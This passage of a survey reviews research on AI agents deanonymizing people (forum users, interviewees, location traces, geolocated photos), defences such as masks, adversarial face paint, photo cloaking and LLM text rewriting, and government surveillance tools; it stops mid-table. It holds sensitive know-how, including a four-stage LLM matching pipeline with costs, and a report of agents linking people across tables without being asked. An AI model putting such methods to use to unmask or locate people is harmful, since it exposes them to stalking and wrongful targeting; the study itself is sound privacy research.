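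The attack needed structured data and experts to choose the weights and margins. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could repeat it with only general instructions in plain English. Each agent received a few of one person's ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates, and had to find that person among 1,000 Netflix records. With eight ratings, the agents and the classical method all succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. With two ratings, an agent using GPT-5 found 79 per cent of people, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the classical method. An agent using Claude 4.5 found only 53 per cent, and its results varied widely between samples. The agents could therefore replace the expert, though they didn't always do better than the classical method.

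### Naming forum users

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on ordinary posts from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agents' answers. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing the user's name, usernames and personal web addresses but keeping universities, towns, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agents then searched the web for the person described.

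The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67 per cent recall) and 25 wrongly, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right (its precision). It gave no name for the remaining quarter or so. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The agent did worse on Reddit, a large collection of forums. Among 25 academics who used their real names as usernames, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Many in the second group wrote about software work in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project.

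Nobody in these tests had tried to hide. Researchers can check an answer only if the person has revealed a name somewhere, and people who do that have little reason to be careful about other details. Lermen and colleagues say the edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They expect precision to carry over to other users better than recall, because an agent that abstains when it should should not guess wrongly more often about careful people. But if an agent sometimes names the wrong person when it can't find the right one, its precision will fall as the share of targets it can't find grows.

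### Matching in four stages

An agent that searches the open web makes it hard to tell how much of its success comes from the language model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that compares a profile with a fixed gallery. It has four stages:

1. A language model reduces each person's posts to a short description.
2. Another model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, much as face-recognition software does with pictures, and the system picks out the most similar candidates.
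3. A stronger model reads the descriptions of those candidates and chooses one or none.
4. The system scores its confidence in each match, and the operator discards matches below a threshold.

The third stage is expensive, so the system uses it only on a shortlist of up to 100 candidates. In the main test, the system started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same people. An employer or stalker who knows someone's name and wants to find their secret account would do the same kind of search.

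| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| First two stages only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method was at a disadvantage because it had to work from a list of 332 attributes, such as cities and programming languages. Part of the improvement comes from details in posts that no such list contains. The 45.1 per cent figure may also be unstable, since a separate analysis in the same paper gives 33 per cent for the same precision and gallery size.

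The system did far worse when it had less information. In another test, it had to link what 9,781 Reddit users wrote in the main film forum with what they wrote in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. When 99 per cent of its matches had to be correct, it linked 2.8 per cent of users overall, 1.2 per cent of those who had mentioned just one film in both places and 17 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third test, the system could use all the topics in a person's Reddit history. Lermen and colleagues split each history into two parts, a year apart, and the system matched about a third of them from a pool of 10,000 candidates at the same level of precision.

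These were all closed-set tests. Lermen and colleagues also ran 5,000 searches for people who had no match in the gallery, and used the results to estimate performance when matches are rare. They concluded that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of the system would still find 9 per cent of matchable people at 90 per cent precision. But 5,000 searches are too few to establish that. With matches that rare, a million searches would produce about nine correct names, so 90 per cent precision would allow only about one wrong name.

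### Interviews without names

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. In 125 of them, scientists described recent research projects. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 of the scientists' interviews that seemed to discuss published work, and AI agents matched six to specific publications, including some single-author theses. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

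Two other groups then tried the same interviews. Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists, though nobody can tell whether they are the same six. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research, and judged that it had named nine people correctly and two wrongly. None of these groups had a list of the true names, so they had to compare the interviews with publications and academic profiles.

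The success rate depends on which interviews are counted. Lermen and colleagues' nine successes are 27 per cent of the 33 interviews they selected but 7 per cent of all 125 scientists. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews. The first run gave confident answers for 124, but 60 of those answers only pointed to Anthropic's dataset. Wen and Li then repeated the searches and kept only the people the agent named consistently, which left 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews. Some of these could still be wrong, because an agent can repeat a mistake.

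To create a test with known answers, Wen and Li used language models to write 822 artificial interviews, based on public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. They kept pages from that forum out of the agents' search results. The five best systems named 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Six of the systems were right on 89 to 97 per cent of the answers that the model had marked as high-confidence.

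People in some occupations were much easier to identify than others. The systems confidently and correctly identified 51 per cent of professors on average, but only 6 per cent of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications usually point to one person, while many actors appear in the same film. Confident answers were also correct less often for actors (48 per cent) than for professors (90 per cent).

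The gap between 3.4 and 48 per cent has at least two causes. The artificial interviews were based on people who had chosen to be public, and most searches of the real interviews used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. The lower figure is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary professional who talks about work without giving a name, though a stronger model might raise it.

Private records can give an agent even more identifying information. In 2006, AOL, an internet company, released its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues selected 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and an agent identified 10 of the people. From 30 ChatGPT conversations, it identified one user, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. The AOL result carries a greater risk of harm than a matched forum account because identifying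 the person behind a search history also links their name to any searches about illness, debt or divorce.

Agents can also identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small invented tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, and asked for an ordinary analysis. Exactly one person appeared in both tables of each pair. Claude 4.5 pointed out the link in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 in at most 25 per cent.

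### What people write and how they write it

These results don't necessarily contradict the scaling law's forecast that identification by writing style would fail in large crowds. That forecast was for a tool that measured writing habits such as the choice of common words and sentence structure. Researchers who study style usually try to exclude the topic, because two people who write about the same subject can look alike.

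Lermen and colleagues' system relies mainly on what people write about. In the test with split Reddit histories, the researchers instructed the model to ignore traits such as sarcasm and swearing, because they are too common, and to look for lasting facts such as a town or profession. Someone who mentions that she is a nurse, keeps bees and lives in a particular small town has supplied three quasi-identifiers, and disguising her writing style would remove little of what the system uses.

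Success still falls as the crowd grows, but more slowly. Recall at 90 per cent precision was 68 per cent with 1,000 Hacker News accounts in the gallery and 55 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated this trend to estimate recall of 45 per cent for a million accounts and 27 per cent for 100 million. A million accounts is a moderate step, about 11 times the gallery they tested, but 100 million is over 1,000 times larger, and forecasts that far out were poor even with the scaling law. The film test also suggests that matching people by content can fail in a crowd of 10,000 when they reveal little.

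*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that combines measurements of writing style with a language model's reasoning to work out who wrote a news article.

### From coordinates to a name

Location records were also hard to turn into names, because free directories often had no entry for a driver's address. Krumm used one in a 2007 study and named only 5 per cent of drivers. Thees and colleagues replaced the directory with AI agents that could search the whole public web.

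The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations for each, centred on the person's true home and workplace. They added invented leisure trips, random location errors and gaps in the data. The agents inferred which place was the home and which the workplace, looked up what kind of building the home was in, and searched public sources for residents who matched both places. The agents stopped if the evidence at any stage was too weak.

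The agents gave 19 names, and 18 were right. The wrong one came from linking a name to an address where that person didn't live. An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes.

Thees and colleagues had also searched for each volunteer by hand, and judged that public sources were enough to identify 25 of the 43.

| What public sources allowed | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Household only | Not identified |
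|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full name | 25 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| The household only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

People who lived in large blocks were harder to name because their coordinates matched many households. About half of the volunteers lived in buildings with more than one household, and the agents were designed to stop at large apartment blocks. People with little online presence were also harder to find, while those listed in a public residential register were easier to find. In two of the five cases where the agents missed someone identifiable, they had found the right name but rejected it because they couldn't confirm the workplace or because the building had several homes. A less cautious search would have named both people, but would probably also have produced more wrong names.

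Nineteen names are too few to measure precision well, and the true figure could plausibly be between 74 and almost 100 per cent. The simulation may also have made homes easier to locate than they would be in noisier commercial data. But its invented leisure trips gave the agents no useful clues, whereas a real trace might include weekly visits to a sports club that publishes its members' names. The agents also relied on a detailed Swiss register of buildings, which some countries lack.

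### Locating a photograph

Photographs may reveal where a person has been, even if that person posts under a false name and carries no phone. A language model that accepts images can use clues such as plants, building styles, street signs and rubbish bins to estimate where someone took a photograph, even if the file contains no coordinates.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models and people could work out where photographs were taken. The researchers took 500 photographs around six Californian cities, including posed selfies and pictures of homes. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the right place, the distance that California's privacy law uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was precise for 20 per cent of the photographs, and GPT-5's for 17 per cent. The 268 people, who had no special training but could search the internet,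 were precise for 6 per cent. When GPT-5 gave an address, its typical error was 4.4 kilometres, compared with 37 kilometres for the people.

Photographs taken in and around homes were harder to locate than portraits taken in public. The models did worst when the useful clues appeared only in reflections, such as those in a car's bodywork, and located about 4 per cent of these pictures precisely. House numbers and number plates were deliberately included in some pictures, so average accuracy for ordinary holiday pictures or indoor selfies could be lower.

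A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which in a city can be home to thousands of people. That is too large an area to pinpoint someone's home, but a pursuer who also knows the person's age and profession may need little more information to find them. Several photographs of the same neighbourhood can narrow the area further.

Newer models do about as well on photographs from around the world. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,536 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Gemini 3.8 Flash located 24 per cent of them to within a kilometre, and GPT-6.1 Sol 17 per cent. The best specialised program located 33 per cent, partly because its database contained other photographs by the people who had taken three-quarters of the test pictures. When Jiang and colleagues removed those photographers' work from the database, the program's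 score fell to 12 per cent.

Some people's photographs appeared in both the test and the database, which makes the old test scores misleading but also points to a real way to find someone. For 568 of the test pictures, the closest match in the database was another photograph by the same person. Copying that photograph's location gave an answer within a kilometre 78 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when the researchers used the closest match by somebody else. Someone who once posted holiday pictures with their locations may therefore have made later, unlabelled pictures easier to place.

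### The cost of a million searches

Running an agent on a million people would cost between $1 million and $4 million at the prices of the Hacker News and Swiss experiments, and less than $500,000 at the price Li paid for each interview. A four-week covert tail costs $184,800, which would cover about 82,000 attempts at the Swiss price of $2.24 each. A single agent taking 17 minutes per person would need 32 years to get through a million people, but 1,000 agents running at once would finish in 12 days.

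The number of wrong names depends on who the million people are. The first two rows below assume they resemble the people in the two studies. The third uses the Swiss results but assumes public sources are enough to identify only one person in ten, instead of 25 in 43.

| Assumption | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the Hacker News users | 669,000 | 74,000 | 90% |
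| Like the Swiss volunteers | 419,000 | 23,000 | 95% |
| Swiss results, but one in ten identifiable | 72,000 | 56,000 | 56% |

The third row is very rough because it rests on one wrong name among the 16 Swiss volunteers who couldn't be identified. It shows how precision can fall sharply when most targets have left too little data to identify them, just as most camera alerts are false when few passers-by are wanted. The cost of each correct name would also rise, from about $5 to $31.

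An advertiser could ignore 74,000 mistakes, but a police force that acted on them would question or arrest innocent people. Checking the names would bring back some of the labour the agents saved. At ten minutes each, the 743,000 names in the first row would take one person about 124,000 hours, or nearly 70 working years. A pursuer could instead raise the confidence threshold and accept fewer names. In the matching test with LinkedIn profiles, 99 per cent precision would mean about 451,000 correct names and 4,600 wrong ones per million targets, if every target had an account in the gallery and the gallery stayed at 89,000.

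Large searches would also face obstacles that small experiments don't. Public directories limit automated visits, and AI companies can look for suspicious use of their models. Lermen and colleagues doubt that the companies could reliably detect this use, because summarising profiles and ranking candidates look like ordinary tasks.

### Stronger models and missing records

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Lermen and colleagues' matching tests used GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, and the Swiss agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wen and Li's results give an idea of how fast models have improved. They compared systems on 143 artificial interviews, each of which at least one system had already solved. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42 per cent of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95 per cent.

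On the full set of 822 interviews, however, the five best systems scored within about one percentage point of each other, although the slowest took six times as long as the fastest. Their main difficulty was finding a page about the right person. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the systems gave the correct answer 91 per cent of the time, but even the system that searched best found the name for only 53 per cent of the interviews. Better searching may raise that figure, but not for people who have no page about them online.

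Removing a web page may not help people whose details a model has already learned in training. Without web search, three models that anyone can download named 15 to 28 per cent of the people in the artificial interviews from their training alone. These people had a public profile, and a model is less likely to have learned about someone who has seldom appeared online.

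## Tests of masks, disguises, adversarial patterns and rewritten text

Hardly anybody in the experiments described so far was trying to avoid identification. Other researchers have tested what happens when people cover or paint their faces, alter their photographs or rewrite their posts.

A disguise can hide part of the face, as a mask does, or mislead the recognition software. An adversarial pattern misleads the software with a design computed to make a neural network produce a wrong result. Most of the face stays visible, and a friend might recognise it at once, but the network converts the picture into the wrong list of numbers.

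In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, Nora's picture from the station camera had a similarity of 0.96 with her passport photograph, and the threshold for naming her was 0.7. Researchers design a pattern by adding stripes or colours to a picture, measuring the similarity, and repeatedly changing the design to lower it. The picture's embedding might become (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its similarity would then be 0.48 with Nora's passport photograph and 0.64 with Ida's, both below the threshold, so the software would name nobody.

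Those changes depend on the network that measured the similarity. Two networks trained on different pictures may both recognise Nora but rely on different details, so a pattern that greatly changes her embedding in one may hardly change it in the other. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) measured this by digitally adding stripes to photographs. Stripes tuned to a version of FaceNet cut the share of genuine pairs it recognised to 0.1 per cent, but a newer type of network, TransFace, still recognised 74 per cent. With stripes tuned to TransFace, TransFace recognised 49 per cent and FaceNet 1 per cent. Some networks are evidently easier to fool whichever network the pattern was designed for, and a person in the street doesn't know which one a camera uses.

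### Ordinary masks

In July 2020 NIST published a test of 89 commercial algorithms, all written before the pandemic, on photographs with digitally added masks. The best algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person about 0.3 per cent of the time without masks and about 5 per cent of the time with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20 to 50 per cent of the time with masks. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more failures. False matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, stayed level or fell slightly.

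Developers adapted to masks within months. By December, NIST had tested 65 newer algorithms, and its *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* gives error rates of 2.4 to 5 per cent for the best of them. Some developers had cut their errors tenfold. In an example on slides by NIST (2020), the failure rate with one type of mask was 43 per cent for software submitted before mid-March and 5 per cent by July. Some of the new software could detect masks by itself and performed well on both masked and unmasked faces.

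NIST compared pairs of photographs and did not search a gallery. A search through millions of faces needs a stricter threshold, so masks probably protect people better against such a search than they did in these tests. The digital masks were also all neatly placed.

In 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 60 combinations of cameras and software on 582 volunteers, who went one at a time through a simulated airport check with and without real masks. The median system identified about 93 per cent of people without masks, according to Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers*. With masks, the median was about 77 per cent and the best system reached 96 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. The department repeated the test in 2021 with 601 people and 50 combinations.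 On average, the systems identified 95 per cent of people without masks and 86 per cent with them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*.

The effect of masks differed between racial groups. Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* reports that even the top systems in 2020 identified fewer than 95 per cent of masked Black volunteers. A mask may therefore hide some people better than others.

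These volunteers cooperated with the camera, which a person in hiding wouldn't do. But the software is several years old, and Grother's searches with a picture of himself in sunglasses suggest that newer algorithms can recognize a partly covered face. None of the masks tested covered the whole face, and even a full covering leaves the wearer's build and gait visible.

### Glasses, shirts and make-up

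*Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reviews 112 methods of concealing a face, including patterned glasses, hats, stickers and projected light. It explains why such patterns often work on a computer but fail outdoors. A worn pattern has to survive printing, the camera's lens, sensor noise, colour correction and video compression before it reaches the face-recognition software. It also has to work from every angle and distance and in any light, and the wearer can't adjust it after leaving home. Patterns designed without allowing for the camera lose much of their effect.

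The in-person tests that exist are mostly small. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on a few people in which patterned glasses made software identify the wearer as somebody else in 81 per cent of the frames of a recorded video. It also cites a patterned T-shirt that hid its wearer from the person detector YOLOv2 with a success rate of 57 per cent. Ibsen and colleagues used YOLOv7, a later version of that detector, in their own work.

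In an experiment on impersonation, researchers printed faces on 100 T-shirts and made 1,608 recordings of eight people wearing them. Three face detectors found the printed face more than 99 per cent of the time. They found the wearer's real face only 8 per cent of the time when wearers hid it with their hands, but 97 per cent of the time when they wore an ordinary mask. In earlier work with the same shirts, two face-recognition systems accepted about 99 per cent of attempts to pass as the printed person.

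The shirts were defeated by a simple software check that marks where the person's body begins and where the lowest face is, and raises an alarm if the face is too far down. On the test recordings, it separated all the shirts from 152 genuine presentations. The best earlier method, a combination of several techniques, had an error rate of about 12.5 per cent. The new check assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable at a border gate but not in a crowd. Ibsen and colleagues also note that detectors make far more errors on kinds of disguise they weren't trained on, so a new disguise may work until researchers study it.

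Face recognition software can still identify a person from a photograph altered to pass as a chosen stranger, because the picture can resemble both people closely enough to match either. *MASQUE* (Kwon and Zhang, 2025) found that several programs for adversarial make-up had this weakness and were much less successful at preventing recognition than at imitating a target. Kwon and Zhang's own program avoids recognition without imitating anyone, and it outperformed the others on both open models and commercial services. However, it adds the make-up to a photograph before the owner posts it, and the test did not include anyone physically wearing the make-up.

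### Painted faces, in pictures and in person

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested face paint in edited photographs and on real people, using the same ten recognition models. For the first test, they had GPT-5.2 redraw 92 photographs of 32 people with patterns on their faces. For the second, three painters applied three of the patterns to 20 volunteers, taking five to ten minutes each time. The researchers took 1,120 photographs of the volunteers with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. The table gives the share of pairs of photographs of the same person that the models correctly matched when faces had the most effective pattern.

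| Model | No paint, in person | Paint, AI-generated pictures | Paint, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (one of two versions) | 99.5% | 16% | 49% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 12% | 95% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 49% | 94% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 26% | 80% |

IResNet100 was among the models that the paint fooled most in the generated pictures, but in the in-person test it missed only one pair in 20. Testing on pictures alone would therefore have been badly misleading about this model, although the simulation ranked the patterns in the right order. A random pattern lowered the in-person average only to 95 per cent, so most of the protection came from tuning the pattern.

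The test conditions favoured face recognition, because each volunteer's photographs were all taken on the same day in good, even lighting. The paint might work better against a search of a very large gallery. Several volunteers reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint, perhaps because phones use a strict threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the paint as a way to make mass surveillance harder, not as a route to complete anonymity, and say that covering the face would usually be simpler and more effective.

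### Choosing where to walk

Software has to detect a person in the picture before it can recognise who they are. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) found that detectors are less confident about people in some parts of a scene than in others, depending on the distance, the angle, the height of the camera and the light. They used four-hour recordings from public cameras in Tokyo, New York and San Francisco to map these weak areas and calculate routes through them.

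The routes modestly lowered the detectors' confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. For the detector most affected, the highest score along these routes averaged 0.71, compared with 0.80 for direct or random routes. The average score was 0.52, compared with 0.59 for direct routes and 0.65 for random ones. If the operator's threshold were 0.5, the camera would still detect the walker at some point on a typical route, and a single good frame may be all the operator needs.

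Shams and colleagues computed the routes' scores from maps of how confidently the software had detected other pedestrians, but nobody walked the routes. They also assumed that the walker has footage from the camera and knows which detector it uses. Someone crossing a city would need the footage and the detector's identity for every camera on the way, and a map made by day may not be accurate at night.

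The camera's operator can use the same map to raise the detector's scores in weak areas. When Shams and colleagues tested this correction, the highest score on the calculated routes went back up to 0.80. The corrected detector found 96 per cent of the people in a test set, up from 93 per cent, but its false-positive rate rose from 19 to 22 per cent.

### Photographs that software can search again

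Photo cloaking programs are meant to protect people's pictures by slightly altering them before they post them online. If a company collects the altered pictures and trains face-recognition software on them, the software learns the wrong features for the person shown and should later fail to recognise her in an unaltered photograph.

Altering pictures can work well against a model trained on them. In a test described in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), the model recognised protected people only 8 per cent of the time, half the rate with an earlier technique. But a company can keep the pictures and later train another model, which the alterations may not fool.

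*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines LowKey and Fawkes, two "cloaking" tools that alter photographs to fool facial recognition. Fawkes had been downloaded over 500,000 times. The owner of a photograph alters it once, and the alteration has to fool every later model, including those trained to resist it. A company that has copied the photograph doesn't need to know about the tool, because it can wait for facial recognition to improve. The paper concludes that cloaking gives a false sense of security. It also rejects the idea that the tools' makers could keep up through an arms race, since a better tool can't change a picture that somebody has already copied.

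The risk that an alteration to a picture will fail builds up over the years, and when it does fail, every copied picture loses its protection at once.

People can also still recognise the person in a cloaked picture. *FoggySight* (2020), a scheme for altering photographs to defeat face-lookup services, leaves faces recognisable because its users want their friends to still enjoy the pictures. A pursuer can therefore show a cloaked picture to someone who knows the target. Cloaking has no effect on passport portraits or on photographs that other people post.

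Covering the face holds up better over time because software can't recover a mouth and nose that the camera never recorded, though newer software can make better use of the eyes and forehead. A stored picture of a masked face that software couldn't match in March 2020 may have become searchable by July.

### Rewriting a text

A person who wants to post anonymously can ask a language model to rewrite her text. Her style and the facts she mentions can each help identify her, so the rewrite has to remove both kinds of clue.

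Writing style can now reveal an author more easily than earlier tests of authorship tools suggested. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews that the organisers of a 2020 machine-learning conference had never published. It gave the right username for 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. When it reported confidence of at least 25 per cent, it was right 87 per cent of the time.

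The models could identify only people whose writing was probably in their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92 per cent of stories by people it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unfamiliar writers. People who have published little are still fairly safe from this method, but deleting old posts doesn't protect someone who has published a lot, because models already trained on those posts don't change.

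Rewriting text with AI only partly concealed who wrote it. In one set of Reddit comments, the share attributed to the correct author fell from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent. Among 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, the number correctly attributed fell from 32 to about 27 or 28. Rewording can leave plots, opinions and favourite subjects intact, and these can help identify the author.

Heavier editing isn't necessarily safer. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a blog post that discussed an article, continued an earlier conversation and asked for advice on the blog's design. Two programs each cut the post to a single sentence, and the attribution software still identified the author from one of those sentences. A rewrite guided by the author's stylistic habits avoided identification and kept all three parts. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* proposes a similar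 defence, in which an LLM agent explains how it recognised an author and that explanation guides the rewriting.

Facts in a text are a separate problem. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) started with 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, each of which an AI agent had already linked to a person or a small group. They anonymised the interviews in several ways, then had three models search the web for the interviewees.

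| Treatment | Interviewees identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Software that removes names, dates and similar details | 26 to 40 |
| An earlier AI anonymiser | 10 to 12 |
| The new method, AURA | 0 to 7 |

The ranges cover the three searching models. The first treatment often fails because a description of an unusual project can identify a scientist as surely as a name. AURA uses a model with web search to find such details, replaces them with vaguer ones, and then checks what a reader could still infer.

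This protection also removed some useful content. AURA's output kept 72 to 76 per cent of the combinations of facts that Li and colleagues thought a researcher would want. That loss may be acceptable in a dataset, but a whistleblower's report might be useless without the details that identify its author. The models used to search for the interviewees were also weaker than the best now available, and once a text is published, as with a photograph, people can try again with later models.

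### Rare and common disguises

All these defences fail if the pursuer succeeds even once. The pursuer can also run different software on the same picture. FaceNet missed half of the painted pairs, while IResNet100 recognised nearly all of them. Accepting a match from either model causes more false alarms, but it means the wearer has to fool both.

A rare disguise is also conspicuous, just as a rare browser setting is. Wei and colleagues point out that a wearable pattern can attract suspicion or legal trouble even if it fools the software. A guard can follow a woman with a striped face without knowing her name. Rewritten text can stand out too. When people supplied the ideas and an AI model wrote or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 identified it as AI-written in 81 per cent of cases. If only one member of a forum posts such text, it links her posts to one another.

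A protection no longer makes its users stand out when many people use it. In a city where nearly everybody wears a mask, wearing one reveals almost nothing, though a law against masks at protests can remove that protection. If most members of a forum let an AI model polish their posts, nobody stands out for polished prose. Tor Browser relies on the same effect.

Wide use also gives developers a reason to adapt their software. Few would retrain it for a pattern that 20 volunteers wore, but surgical masks were so common in 2020 that many did so within months. This didn't recover all the lost accuracy: the best error rate on masked faces that December was 2.4 per cent, about eight times the rate for uncovered faces in July. When the photograph on file also showed a mask, false matches were typically 10 to 100 times as common as when it showed a bare face, because the software rated many more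 pairs of different people as similar.

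## Surveillance systems in use by governments

Few governments publish a list of the surveillance systems they have bought, so outsiders learn about them mostly from contracts, leaked documents, court files and answers to information requests. The systems people face in public may differ from the software researchers chose for their tests of masks, patterns and rewritten text.

These sources make some governments more visible than others. US agencies publish many of their contracts, so they dominate most lists of known customers, while a country that publishes nothing can appear to have no surveillance systems. Secret services rarely appear in these sources. Sales documents describe what a vendor promised, often years ago. Police press releases tend to cover arrests, and lawsuits tend to cover mistakes, so neither is a fair sample of ordinary use.

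### Locations from the advertising trade

*Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, draws on all of these sources. Webloc is an ad-based surveillance system that the Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed and the US company Penlink now sells.

Phone locations reach such systems in two ways. The first is through auctions in which companies bid to show an advertisement in an app. Each auction lasts less than a second, and dozens or hundreds of bidders receive data about the user, which can include location. A surveillance company can join the auction itself or buy the data from a broker. The second is through software that app makers build into their products to analyse users or show advertisements. This software can read whatever the app can read, so a weather app with permission to use the phone's location may also reveal it to the software's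 owner. In both cases, the record usually links a time and place to the phone's advertising ID.

The claim that Webloc covers 500 million devices comes from a reseller's 2021 proposal to El Salvador's police, and the figure includes devices located at least once a month. The claim of three years of history comes from a 2023 document about a contract with a US agency. Citizen Lab couldn't establish how many devices the system covers today. A screenshot in the reseller's proposal shows 81 GPS positions sent by apps on one man's phone in Abu Dhabi over five days.

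A customer can draw an area on a map and list the phones that were there, or ask which phones were in two areas. An example search of places in Italy and Romania returned 1,433 location records and showed that two phones had been in both countries. The customer can then use a map of where a phone spends its days and nights to infer a likely workplace and home. The proposal states that the system's purpose is to find the person behind the device, and suggests sending "ground forces" to the places a suspect visits.

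Much advertising data is wrong, especially about location. Citizen Lab argues that this hardly matters in a targeted search, since 90 per cent of the data can be flawed as long as the target's phone is in it. This is true if some of the target's own records are accurate, because the searcher can ignore everyone else's. In a dragnet search, however, the same errors can place an innocent person's phone at the scene of a crime.

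Penlink replied that Citizen Lab had relied on inaccurate information or misunderstood its business. Penlink says Webloc now contains only locations tied to device identifiers, with no data on age, sex or interests, and that its suppliers obtain users' consent.

Citizen Lab confirmed these customers, among others:

| Customer | Evidence of use or purchase |
|---|---|
| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Licences for Webloc and its companion Tangles worth up to $2.3 million, September 2025 to September 2026 |
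| US Navy intelligence | Annual licences bought in 2021 |
| Los Angeles police | 1,319 queries of the Cobwebs system in 2023, up from 136 in 2022 |
| El Salvador's national police | Used from January 2021 to January 2022 |
| Hungarian domestic intelligence | Used since at least 2022; the government bought six more Webloc licences in March 2026 |

Citizen Lab also sent 96 information requests to authorities in 14 European countries and to six EU bodies. None confirmed using Webloc, though Europol, the EU's police agency, said it held documents about the system and refused to release them. Of 44 British police forces, five said they had no relevant information and 39 would neither confirm nor deny having any.

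Citizen Lab takes the 39 refusals as a hint that some police forces have Webloc, but they are weak evidence because a central police unit had given forces a standard reply. The Home Office's answers are more suggestive, because it denied having products from five competing vendors but refused to answer about Webloc.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

ICE had bought phone location data before. In 2023 an internal report by its parent department, Homeland Security, found that ICE and other agencies had broken federal law when buying it. ICE said it stopped using the data late that year, then bought Webloc licences in September 2025. Tangles, sold with Webloc, searches social media for a person's posts, contacts and activities. A leaked proposal also describes a function that searches for people by photograph.

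ICE agents can also use facial recognition on the street. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked emails, that agents had a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone, and the app compares the face with government photographs, including pictures taken at border crossings. It can return a name, a birth date and immigration details. According to a Homeland Security document that 404 Media later obtained, people can't decline the scan, and the government keeps the app's photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

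The app also makes it harder for people to hide their identity by carrying no papers and giving no name. Officers used to have to take such a person to a station for fingerprinting to identify her, but an agent may now be able to do so on the street. However, if she is not in the gallery of photos the app searches, any name it returns is wrong. In January 2026, 404 Media reported an official's testimony in an Oregon court case that agents had scanned one woman twice and received two different names.

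### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publish far more about their use of facial recognition than ICE does. They usually put cameras on a van in a busy street for a few hours and compare each passing face with a watchlist. According to a High Court judgment on the practice, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the software immediately deletes the numerical template of any face that raises no alert. After an alert, officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. The Met delete the watchlist within 24 hours and most of the footage within 31 days.

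The first row below comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the second from its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026). The other two rows are sums of the entries in its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Some of the periods overlap.

| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Confirmed false alerts | Arrests |
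|---|---|---|---|---|
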